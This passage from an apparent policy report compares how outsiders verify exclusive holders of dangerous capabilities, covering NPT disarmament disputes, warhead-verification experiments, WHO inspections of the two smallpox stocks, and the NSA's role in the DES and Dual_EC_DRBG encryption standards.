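A letter to the British government before the lawsuit might have satisfied that test, but it would not have helped against the treaty's other four nuclear-weapon states, which refused to appear. Even if the Marshall Islands had won against Britain, the UN Charter leaves enforcement of the court's judgments to the Security Council, where Britain has a veto.

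The treaty's members also meet every five years to review how it is working. The 2026 conference, which ended in New York on 22 May, was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the final deadlock mainly to a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer included an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

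The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about a great deal, but according to Flatoff and Kimball they worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft disarmament text. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says they also removed milder requests for transparency and accountability. The last draft called only for "constructive dialogue", but it kept one modest check. At the next conference, the other members would have discussed in person the reports that the five write about themselves. This proposal lapsed with the rest of the document, and the next conference is in 2031.

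The non-nuclear majority stopped the United States from deleting text that supported the treaty banning nuclear tests, but that text lapsed too.

Leaving the treaty is the strongest sanction the non-nuclear members have. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and a threat by a large group to leave might worry the five nuclear states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, came close to this argument in 2026 when she told journalists, as Inter Press Service reported, that the nuclear states were wrong to assume others would keep their side regardless. But a country that leaves and builds a bomb frightens its neighbours at least as much as it frightens Washington or Moscow, and it risks sanctions or an attack while it is building. Members that punished the nuclear states this way would cause the spread of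 weapons that they joined the treaty to prevent.

### Who gets to inspect whom

Some of this imbalance shows up in arms control generally. A team at a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, took 128 agreements from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre and coded each for the power to see and inspect, the burden of reporting and compliance, and the power to challenge a finding. The power to inspect and the burden rose almost together, while the power to challenge lagged behind both. Agreements between two parties tended to have inspections and heavy obligations, while those with many members offered more consultation and weaker inspection.

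This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* says teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. The coding also records whether an agreement has a mechanism but not who must submit to it, which makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty look rather mild. The power to challenge here belongs to the inspected party, so a non-nuclear state could have a full right to appeal the IAEA's findings and still have no way to bring a complaint about Article VI.

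Other work on the same database clarifies when strong checks arise. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, find that the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms from two-party agreements. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, score agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how far inspectors can go and whether a visit can be refused. The highest scorers are START I (59), New START (57) and the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles (54), all between Washington and Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 19, although Wan and colleagues find that more dangerous weapons do get somewhat stronger checks on average.

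Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since each side could demand from the other whatever it conceded. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which ranks fourth with a score of 49, doesn't fit this explanation, because inspectors went into Iranian plants and Iran inspected nobody. Strong checks seem possible between equals, or when powerful states want to check a weaker one. Non-nuclear states that want to check the five nuclear-weapon states are in neither position. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have not formally demanded inspections of a suspected violator backed by a great power, and under Article VI the suspects are the great powers themselves.

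### Inspectors who have to stay ignorant

Disarmament under inspection would be hard to arrange even if the five nuclear-weapon states were willing. The consultants of 1946 thought that an inspector must know as much as the operator, but under the Non-Proliferation Treaty an inspector from a non-nuclear state must not learn that much about a warhead. Detailed measurements would reveal the warhead's shape and contents, so a state that shared them would be helping someone else to build one. A report by the research institute NORSAR (2012) on joint work by Norway and Britain explains that free access to warheads would breach both sides' obligations under the treaty and expose national secrets.

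Earlier treaties mostly avoided the difficulty by counting missiles. Under the INF treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while their Soviet counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. Missiles, their factories and their launchers are large, but a warhead without its missile can sit in any bunker. If a treaty required governments to destroy warheads, a host could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. The inspector would therefore face an especially awkward kind of property check, to find out whether each object was what its owner said.

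The most developed official attempt to design such a check was the Trilateral Initiative, in which Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked together from 1996 to 2002. The two governments wanted to put plutonium and uranium from their weapons programmes under permanent international monitoring. In 1993 the United States had offered the IAEA ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium, but could have taken them back at any time. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants considered four levels of ambition. At the lowest, the IAEA would accept only material with no secret features. At the two highest, it would confirm that objects were warheads or particular warhead parts, or even watch workers remove the warheads from their missiles. The participants chose the second-lowest level, at which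 the IAEA would accept plutonium in secret shapes without trying to establish that it came from a warhead.

An attribute verification system tests each sealed container for a few agreed features, or attributes. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list three: the container holds plutonium, the plutonium has less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten of plutonium-239, and its mass is above an agreed minimum. The ratio separates plutonium suitable for weapons from most of what power reactors produce. A gamma-ray detector identifies the isotopes by the energies of their gamma rays, and a neutron counter provides the other data needed to calculate the mass.

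Inspectors already used such instruments in civil plants, but the raw readings from a weapon component are secret. The engineers therefore put the instruments behind an information barrier, which shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Shielded cabinets keep signals from getting in or out. The computers have no hard drives. They hold the readings only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and a "security watchdog" cuts the power if anyone breaks in.

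A barrier like this protects the host's secrets, but it also stops the inspector from seeing whether the instrument works. The host worries that the instrument will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that it will show a yes for any object. An inspector would normally test an instrument on a known sample that resembles the real stock. Here the stock is secret, so the inspector may examine only samples that don't resemble it.

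Langner and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving the machine two modes. In open mode, used for harmless samples, the inspector can see all the data. In secure mode, the machine shows only a yes or no. They kept the security circuits separate from the measuring circuits so that the measuring equipment would receive no information about the mode and should behave identically in both. This is sensible, but two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because that mode hid the diagnostic information. The faults were presumably accidental, but a dishonest host would want to install a machine that behaves differently when nobody may see the readings.

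Passing all three tests also does not prove that an object is a warhead part, since a plain lump of weapons plutonium of sufficient mass would pass them too. The tests were still good enough for the Trilateral Initiative, whose purpose was to keep plutonium from returning to weapons. They would not be good enough for a treaty that limited the number of warheads, because a host with spare plutonium could have inspectors count lumps of it as dismantled weapons.

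The participants also had to decide how many containers to test. Shea says they assumed that losing about 1% of the stock could matter strategically. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers and the host has emptied ten. An inspector must test about 260 at random to have a 95% chance of picking at least one empty container. Heavy shielding around the containers slows each measurement, so a slow and unreliable machine makes it hard to test that many.

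By November 2001 the two countries were close to a model agreement. Then the new Bush and Putin administrations lost interest, and in 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it. Shea later wrote in a conference abstract that the governments decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Scientists demonstrated a further prototype in 2009. In its final report, the working group had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. The job might have been harder than that suggests, given the difficulties that Langner and colleagues describe, but technical difficulties did not end the project. Even if the agreements had been concluded, they would have let Russia and the United States decide which material to submit and when.

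### Norway plays a nuclear power

The Trilateral Initiative involved two nuclear states and an international agency. In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study what a non-nuclear state could do by itself, apparently the first collaboration of its kind. They acted out the dismantlement of a warhead, with Norway playing "Torland", a nuclear power, and Britain playing "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons. In December 2008 the Luvanian inspectors visited Torland's facilities and negotiated what they would be allowed to do, and in June 2009 they returned to follow one weapon through dismantlement.

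Swapping the roles kept real British secrets out of the exercise. As further precautions, according to the UK government (2012), the exercises took place in Norway, and the "Odin class" weapon was really a source of cobalt-60, a radioactive material unrelated to warheads. In 2010 the countries switched roles, and Britain hosted an exercise on how the host's safety and security rules affect inspection. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, a paper by the two governments, concludes that anyone developing inspection methods has to take these rules into account. A host may have good reasons to keep unfamiliar electronics away from high explosives, but an inspector has trouble telling those reasons from an excuse.

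British and Norwegian engineers also designed an information barrier together, expecting that each side would trust a device it had helped to design. Joint design helps both sides trust the plans, but it does not entirely settle whether they can trust the device used in an inspection, because whoever stores it beforehand could tamper with it. A common suggestion is to make several copies and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged one copy in ten, the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of using it, and otherwise may find it among the copies taken home. But the host will not let the inspector take home the copy that measured the secret object, since it may still contain secret readings. The inspector must also be able to recognise a rigged chip when dismantling the other copies.

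Secrecy is a problem even between countries that both know how to make warheads. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011, in which American and British teams played two fictional nuclear powers. They too had to negotiate the equipment, and then a protocol for using it. Work of this kind has continued as exercises. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a Vienna centre for disarmament and non-proliferation, reports on another exercise, this one in verifying warheads themselves, where the balance between confidence and intrusiveness was again a central issue.

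### Matching two warheads without measuring either

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. An information barrier measures the object and then hides the measurement, whereas their method compares the object with a warhead the inspector already believes to be real and, if the two match, leaves no record of either. They borrowed the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering unpredictable challenges. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes how the inspection would work.

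A beam of neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the detectors would normally record a sort of X-ray picture of the warhead, which the inspector is not allowed to see. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count. *ZKPs* (2020) compares the result to laying a photographic positive over its negative, which leaves an even grey.

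The steps are:

1. The two sides agree on a total, which is the count each detector would show if the beam struck it with no object in the way.
2. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, for example from a missile on active duty.
3. The host, alone, preloads several sets of detectors. Each detector gets the agreed total minus the count that the reference warhead should add at that position.
4. The inspector chooses an angle and a beam energy, and the host brings out the detector sets prepared for them.
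5. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which go behind the objects under inspection.
6. Both sides watch the exposure and count the results. A true match gives the same total everywhere, apart from random noise.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000. A detector behind a thick part of the reference warhead registers only 1,800 neutrons, so the host preloads it with 3,200. A detector behind a thin part registers 4,100, so the host preloads it with 900. After the exposure, both detectors show about 5,000, and the inspector cannot tell which was behind the thick part.

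Neutrons arrive at random, so the counts will not be exactly 5,000. The typical spread of such a count is its square root, here about 71. If the host submits a dummy that lets 500 more neutrons through at one position, the detector there counts about 5,500, which exceeds the expected total by about seven times the spread. The chance that a genuine match would deviate this much is well below one in a hundred billion. A discrepancy of 100 is only 1.4 times the spread and could easily be chance. If the inspector repeats the measurement 25 times and adds up the results, that discrepancy grows to 2,500 while the spread grows only to 354, so the discrepancy is again about seven times the spread.

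The noise must not reveal anything either. If the host could preload exactly 3,200 counts, only the remaining 1,800 would vary, and the spread would be 42 instead of 71. After many repetitions, an inspector could work out the secret count from the size of the noise. The host therefore preloads the detectors with a real neutron source, whose output also varies randomly. The two random counts then add up to a total with a spread of 71 at every position. The method gives "zero knowledge" in the sense that an inspector could have generated the same numbers at home without ever seeing a warhead.

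A dishonest host might preload the detectors to suit the dummy. This is where the random assignment in step 5 matters. With one reference warhead and one dummy, the host can bring one set of detectors that suits each, but has only an even chance that the inspector will pair them up correctly. With ten objects in all, nine of them dummies, the host's chance of a lucky assignment is one in ten. The measurement itself may also miss a mismatch. If it does so 10% of the time, the host's total chance of getting away with it is

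0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Philippe and colleagues think a detection probability of 0.81 may already be enough to deter a host. By the deterrence formula given earlier, it is enough if the host would lose at least about a quarter as much by getting caught as it would gain by cheating successfully. Three independent rounds reduce the host's chance of success to less than 1%.

A host that cheats also risks revealing its own secrets. If the preloads do not match the object, the difference shows up in the counts, and the inspector may learn something about the design. Philippe and colleagues treat this risk as a deterrent. But an honest host that makes a mistake in the preloads runs the same risk, and a cautious weapons laboratory may worry more about that than about the inspector's doubts.

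### What the experiment showed

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood in place of a warhead. The detectors were seven glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron can make a droplet burst into a visible bubble, which stays in place and can be counted. The tubes contain no electronics that the host could tamper with or the inspector could use to spy, and the host preloads them by making some bubbles in advance.

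A four-minute exposure with no object in the way gave about 120 bubbles per tube. Philippe and colleagues added up ten exposures for each arrangement, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles. They then combined the deviations at the seven positions into a single score, which should be around 7 for a true match.

| Arrangement under the hood | Score | Chance of a score at least this high from a true match |
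|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453.4 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 132.7 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 87.8 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The matching arrangement left no visible pattern, and the method easily detected the cruder fakes. Whether it detected the aluminium cube depends on the threshold the parties have agreed on. If they reject any score that a true match would reach or exceed less than 5% of the time, they would reject the cube, but also one genuine item in twenty. With a 1% threshold, they would accept the cube. Counting four times as many bubbles would make the cube easier to detect by doubling the discrepancy relative to the noise.

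The experiment supports the principle, but a treaty would need much more than this test, which used one angle, one beam energy and no nuclear material. A cheat who knew the angle could arrange very different objects to stop the same number of neutrons in that direction, so the full method lets the inspector choose among many angles. Philippe and colleagues also had to correct for small differences in the tubes' sensitivity and for bubbles hidden behind others in the photographs. In a real inspection, such errors could leave a faint trace of the secret pattern, so the host would want them as small as possible.

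### Where the first real warhead comes from

The method depends on the reference warhead being real. If it is a dummy and the other objects are copies of it, they will match it at every angle, no matter how many neutrons the test uses, and the inspector will certify a collection of dummies.

Inspectors who may not look inside a warhead have to judge it by how its owner treats it. A government that relies on its missiles for deterrence has a strong reason to put real warheads on them, so a warhead that an inspector picks without warning from a missile on duty is probably real. To give the inspector an even chance of picking a dummy, the government would have to put dummies on half of its missiles, which would weaken its deterrent. The inspector would then have to keep the chosen warhead under seal and in sight until the comparison.

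This works less well for other weapons. Each design needs its own reference warhead, but governments are likely to offer old warheads in storage among the first for dismantling, and there may be no missile on duty carrying the same model. A host could also prepare if it knew years ahead which missiles would be open to selection. An attribute test on the reference warhead would at least confirm that it contained plutonium, but the two sides would again argue about who built the information barrier.

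Inspectors also learn nothing from a match about warheads that the host has not declared. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system, with a working software prototype, that would let a government commit itself cryptographically to a secret list of its warheads and later prove statements about the list without revealing the rest. The list would be difficult to alter afterwards, but the system would not detect a warhead that was never on it. To find one, inspectors would have to look for the activities around it, such as guarding, transport and plutonium production. Most of those activities are not evidence of a violation in a country that has made nuclear weapons legally for decades.

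## The last two stocks of smallpox virus

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). In 1980 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's (WHO) member states, declared the disease eradicated, but laboratories still had the virus, variola. The number of laboratories known to hold it fell from 1977, and by the end of 1983 only two were left (National Academies, 1999, *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus*). These were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. In 1994 the Russian stock moved to VECTOR, a state virology centre at Koltsovo in Siberia.

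CDC and VECTOR are still the only places allowed to keep live variola. Both laboratories submit their experiments to outsiders for approval and let inspectors into their buildings, which makes this one of the closest real examples of exclusive possession under conditions set by outsiders. By contrast, nobody can enforce the nuclear-weapon states' promise to disarm.

### Permission to experiment

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), a report to the Assembly, sets out the main rules. Any work with live variola needs WHO's permission and must take place in a maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two sites. Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to make it from DNA, and no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of its genome. The Assembly has repeatedly said that the two laboratories should eventually destroy their stocks.

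An advisory committee that WHO convened in 1999 reviews the research. Officially it only gives advice, but the National Academies describe it as approving or rejecting proposals. According to CDC slides, it votes every year on all work with live variola, and a proposal needs, among other things, convincing earlier results with related viruses and a reason to use variola itself. In 2018 the committee assessed ten ongoing projects, and WHO approved them.

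The committee's members come from all of WHO's regions. WHO lists David Ulaeto, a scientist at a British defence laboratory, as its chair, and the members include a safety officer at a university in Karachi. Members can judge a proposal even if their own countries hold no variola, because scientists elsewhere study related viruses and run high-containment laboratories for other diseases. The consultants of 1946 feared that inspectors would know much less than operators. With smallpox that gap is fairly small, because many more people know how to handle dangerous viruses than have access to variola.

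### Five days in Atlanta

WHO also sends teams of independent experts to inspect both sites. WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to the CDC in May 2017. The team spent one day inspecting the laboratory, its machinery, the virus store and an isolation hospital for exposed staff. They also read logbooks, risk assessments and accident reports. They found that trainers had not consistently signed the training records, and recommended a review of how staff tape their gloves to their suits. None of the findings was in the most serious of the three grades, which calls for immediate correction.

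Assessing whether a laboratory is safe is a property check, and containment specialists seem able to do it well. They are much less able to find misconduct. WHO usually schedules visits during the annual maintenance shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the laboratory, so that inspectors can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. The 2017 team therefore saw nobody at work, though it partly compensated by choosing a past transfer of material and watching the security footage of it. Only two of the inspectors could enter the long-term store.

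Unlike uranium, variola multiplies, so a complete set of vials doesn't show that no virus has left the building.

An experiment that nobody proposed could escape both checks, because the committee reviews written proposals and the inspectors judge how safely the laboratory operates. Neither group looks for virus elsewhere. Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) reports a US intelligence assessment that Russia probably hides some smallpox virus for military use. If that is right, the hidden virus is unlikely to be in the freezers that WHO inspects.

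Between inspections, outsiders depend on what the holders tell them. A forum post, *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus (smallpox) collection*, drew attention to a freezer that was broken for four months in 2021, but the information came from CDC's own update to the committee, which WHO recorded. After an explosion at VECTOR in September 2019, The Moscow Times (2019) quoted VECTOR's assurance that nobody had been working with biological materials in the building. Inspection reports reach the public late, after WHO has removed sensitive details. The report on a May 2022 visit to Atlanta, WHO (2024), has a 2024 reference number.

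In 2017 two representatives of VECTOR accompanied the inspectors in Atlanta as observers, though they had to leave for the team's private discussions and for the presentation of its findings. This arrangement is stronger than it looks because it exposes each holder to people who do the same work and hold the same virus, which would be impossible if there were only one holder.

### A war and a withdrawal

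In 2007 the Assembly asked WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show that the gaps have often been longer. One team left VECTOR on 2 February 2019, and the next arrived on 2 October 2023, four years and eight months later. The explosion happened between those visits. The pandemic probably explains part of the delay, since the CDC also went almost three years without a visit. Russia's isolation after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may explain some of the rest, but inspectors were still able to return to VECTOR in November 2025, roughly on schedule.

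The US withdrawal from WHO then raised a new doubt. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, and a week later the government told the CDC to stop working with WHO. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, warned that Americans who wanted to inspect the Russian laboratory "need to be part of W.H.O.", as Talk With Rattan reported. On 22 January 2026, CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the government would deal with WHO only to carry out the exit. WHO inspectors were still in Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May. WHO (2026) reported no problems that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to deal with the smaller ones.

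Both governments kept admitting inspectors even when they had convenient excuses to refuse. But WHO probably could not have forced either of them. In its 2018 report, WHO asked the CDC for an action plan within 30 days but named no penalty for missing the deadline. When inspectors did not receive a document they had requested about fumigation at the isolation hospital, they left the point open for the next visit.

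If a holder refused altogether, WHO could withhold approval for research, tell other governments and presumably withdraw the laboratory's official status, but the holder would still have the virus. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments as a treaty does. Tougher measures would have to come from individual governments or from the UN Security Council, where both holders have a veto.

A holder that refused inspections would mainly lose other people's trust. David Evans, a Canadian virologist who has inspected the CDC's smallpox laboratory twice, told reporters that cooperation with WHO lowers suspicions of illicit work. Without that cooperation, rival governments might assume that the holder was developing a weapon, and perhaps start a programme of their own. In the deterrence formula, this suspicion makes up most of L. It is probably enough to keep the inspections going, because they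 are such a small burden on a holder. It might not deter a government that badly wanted a weapon, especially one that expected to keep the work secret.

### Destruction, but not yet

The holders would give up much more by destroying the stocks than by allowing an inspection, and they have never had to destroy them. An early deadline passed in 1993, and the World Health Assembly agreed on a new plan for destruction in 1996, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Ministers Weighing Destruction of Final Smallpox Stocks* (2011). In 1999 the Assembly let both laboratories keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). The research was not finished in time, so the Assembly authorised "further, temporary, retention" in its *Smallpox eradication* (2002).

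In 2006 a group of African countries proposed 30 June 2010 as the new date for destroying the stocks, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group. The Assembly could not agree, mainly because the United States refused, the South-North Development Monitor reported. In 2007 and 2011 the Assembly again declared that the stocks should be destroyed, but again set no date.

At the 2011 meeting a Malaysian diplomat said there was "no longer scientific justification" for keeping the virus, Dawn reported. Iran, speaking for 20 countries according to Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011), also wanted both stocks destroyed. They could cite a 2010 review for WHO, which had found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. These countries also bear much of the risk, because people no longer get vaccinated against smallpox and a leak could spread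 far beyond the country that caused it. In 2019 WHO held 2.8 million doses of vaccine, and four rich countries had pledged another 27 million. The world had an estimated 600 to 700 million doses in total, but the People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* questions whether everyone would get a fair share in an outbreak.

Russia replied in 2011 that it lacked sufficient guarantees about the vaccines, and that "destruction will be irreversible". Russia and the United States also feared that other countries had secretly kept the virus for use as a weapon. The European Union, Canada, Israel and China, among others, supported them, so the dispute was not simply between countries that had the virus and countries that did not. Retention also has American critics. *Destroy All Samples of the Smallpox Virus*, an opinion piece in The Scientist during the 2022 mpox outbreak, argues that keeping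 samples exposes the United States to disinformation about bioweapons.

Hidden stocks elsewhere are a good reason to have vaccines and drugs ready, but they justify keeping live virus only if scientists need it to develop those products. When WHO's committee considered this in 2018, most members thought that new vaccines required no live virus beyond the studies already approved. They were divided over diagnostic tests, but a majority thought that developing antiviral drugs still required live virus. Regulators had just approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, and the committee wanted a second one that worked differently. Outside experts thus gave some support to keeping the virus, though on narrower grounds than the holders' general appeals to caution.

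The deadlines were weak mainly because the Assembly required the laboratories to destroy the virus only once crucial research was complete and the member states had reached a consensus on the date. The holders were part of that consensus and also carried out the research. Some of the demand for research came from the American government, since the CDC slides mention requests from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. In 2012 the People's Health Movement complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of approved projects was rising, although the major review had found the programme close to its end. The stages of the American atomic plan of 1946 had a similar weakness.

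The states without the virus could not make the holders give it up, but they did win some tighter rules on its use. American plans to genetically engineer variola alarmed many governments in 2005, according to a briefing reproduced in the People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*. The next year African and other developing countries asked for a ban on such work and for stronger oversight. The 2007 resolution provided for inspections every two years and public reports, and WHO's rules as revised in 2016 forbid genetic engineering of the virus.

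By 2024, supporters of keeping the virus had largely prevailed. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* records that the committee advised by consensus that research should continue, and that the Assembly endorsed this advice. The Assembly plans to review the matter by 2029, thirty years after it approved temporary retention in 1999.

Even if the two holders agreed on a date to destroy their stocks, they would still have to trust each other, because witnesses can watch technicians destroy a set of vials but cannot confirm that no others exist. Before the 2014 Assembly, The Independent noted that the conflict over Ukraine was likely to make each holder more suspicious that the other would keep some of the virus.

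### Virus outside the two laboratories

A government may not know what stocks it has. Grens reports in *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* that, that same year, an FDA researcher clearing out a storage unit on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found several decades-old vials of smallpox. WHO counted 16 suspect vials, six of which contained live virus. The vials dated from the 1950s, so the United States had kept smallpox in an unauthorised place for about thirty years after the world's known stocks were supposedly in two laboratories.

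WHO's inspectors visit only the two official sites, so they could not have found the vials. The authorities moved the vials to the CDC for testing, and staff then destroyed them in front of WHO personnel and other witnesses. The American government seems to have behaved properly once it knew about the vials. Its earlier assurances were wrong because of poor record-keeping, so the breach was unintentional. The discovery also makes it more plausible that other forgotten samples exist, in countries that might be slower to report them.

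DNA synthesis is a more serious challenge to exclusive possession. In 2015 a WHO advisory group concluded that the risk of smallpox returning had increased, and in 2016 WHO's committee learned that scientists had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. Until then, keeping others from acquiring the smallpox virus had mostly meant guarding the known samples and hoping there were no hidden ones. Now it also depends on what laboratories worldwide do, and WHO inspects only two of them. Its ban on making the smallpox virus from DNA is a recommendation, which governments are supposed to write into their own laws or safety guidelines.

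Some American officials cited synthesis as a reason to keep the stocks. Inger Damon of the CDC and her co-authors wrote in 2014 that it made final destruction "problematic", and Jimmy Kolker of the US health department said officials had become less sure that existing countermeasures would work, according to The Scientist. But synthesis also weakens Russia's argument from 2011. If scientists could recreate the virus in an emergency, destroying the samples would be easier to reverse than the Russian envoy said, and keeping them would have less benefit.

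The ban on making variola applies whatever the purpose, like the ban on national uranium mines in the 1946 plan, but a laboratory is much easier to hide than a mine.

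## The US National Security Agency and encryption standards

In the 1970s, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, knew far more about breaking ciphers than academics or businesses did. It had no outside checkers who knew nearly as much as it did, as the two smallpox laboratories do. The NSA helped to choose the cipher that American banks would use, and the public had to trust that it would not weaken that cipher for its own benefit. Much of what the agency knew then is now public, so it is possible to measure how far behind its critics were.

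### A cipher with unexplained tables

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret string of ones and zeros. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all.

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM offered one, and the bureau asked the NSA to assess it. The bureau adopted the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and published every step of it. DES splits a message into 64-bit blocks and scrambles each block in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes part of the key into half of the block, then looks up the result in eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four.

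Apart from the S-boxes, DES only moves bits around and adds them together. Without them, an attacker who knew a few messages and their encrypted versions could find the key by solving simple equations. The S-boxes prevent this, but badly chosen S-boxes could leave a shortcut known only to whoever chose them.

IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the cipher's tables, and critics suspected a trapdoor. Martin Hellman of Stanford University and several colleagues examined the tables in 1976. They found some regularities that seemed to strengthen the cipher and others that seemed to weaken it, but could not tell what the designers had intended.

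The critics' other complaint was about the key. An earlier IBM cipher had used 128 bits, and DES used only 56, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1977 Hellman and Whitfield Diffie argued that about $20 million would pay for a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys per second. Such a machine could try every key in

2^56 / 10^12 ≈ 72,000 seconds,

or 20 hours. With a 64-bit key, it would have needed seven months. Defenders of DES disputed the price and how soon anyone could build the machine, but anyone who distrusted Diffie and Hellman's figures could put in their own.

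The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and published a short unclassified summary in April 1978. It reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, and had not tampered with the design. The senators had access to classified material but could not publish the reasons behind the S-boxes. They could only pass on the NSA's assurance that it knew of no mathematical weakness in the cipher, so anyone who distrusted the agency in 1977 had little reason to change their mind.

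### Sixteen years behind

Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen pattern of bits. Mixing in the key alters both messages in the same way, so the difference between them stays the same whatever the key is. The S-boxes change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. The attacker can work out parts of the key by following the most likely changes through the rounds.

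DES resists this attack unusually well. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found survives two rounds about once in 234 attempts. To reveal the key, it has to survive six such pairs of rounds, which happens about once in 234^6, or roughly 2^47, attempts. The attacker would need the victim to encrypt about 2^47 chosen blocks, roughly a million gigabytes, under a single key. Randomly chosen tables would have made the attack far easier, and even small changes to the real ones could weaken the cipher.

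Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained why in 1994. IBM had known about the method by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. For any difference between two inputs to an S-box, there are 32 possible pairs, and one of IBM's rules allowed at most eight of them to produce the same output difference. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

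Public researchers were therefore about sixteen years behind on this point. But in 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which the tables resist much less well, probably because neither the NSA nor IBM had thought of it.

The critics were right that the key was too short, though they were wrong about the S-boxes. A declassified NSA history says that the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes but pressed IBM to shorten the key to 48 bits, and that they compromised on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Diffie and Hellman had predicted such a machine 21 years earlier, using only the published key length and some guesses about chip prices.

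NIST chose the successor to DES in a public competition where entrants explained their designs and tried to break each other's. A Belgian design won in 2000 and became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

### The generator with a possible back door

Even a strong cipher is useless if an attacker can guess the key. Computers usually make keys with a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. In 2006 NIST standardised four such generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA.

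Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a very large set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The standard specified two points, P and Q, without explaining where they came from.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed what someone could do with a number e for which P = e × Q:

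1. The generator holds a secret number s. It computes the point s × Q and outputs most of the bits of one of its coordinates.
2. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits and so recovers the point s × Q.
3. The attacker multiplies this point by e, which gives s × P.
4. The generator derives its next secret number from s × P, so the attacker can now predict everything that follows.

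A suitable e exists for any two such points on this curve. Someone who chooses e first and calculates P from it knows e, while everyone else would have to do the impossible calculation to find it. Shumow and Ferguson could therefore prove that the design allowed a back door, but they could not determine mathematically whether anyone knew e. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of having put a back door there.

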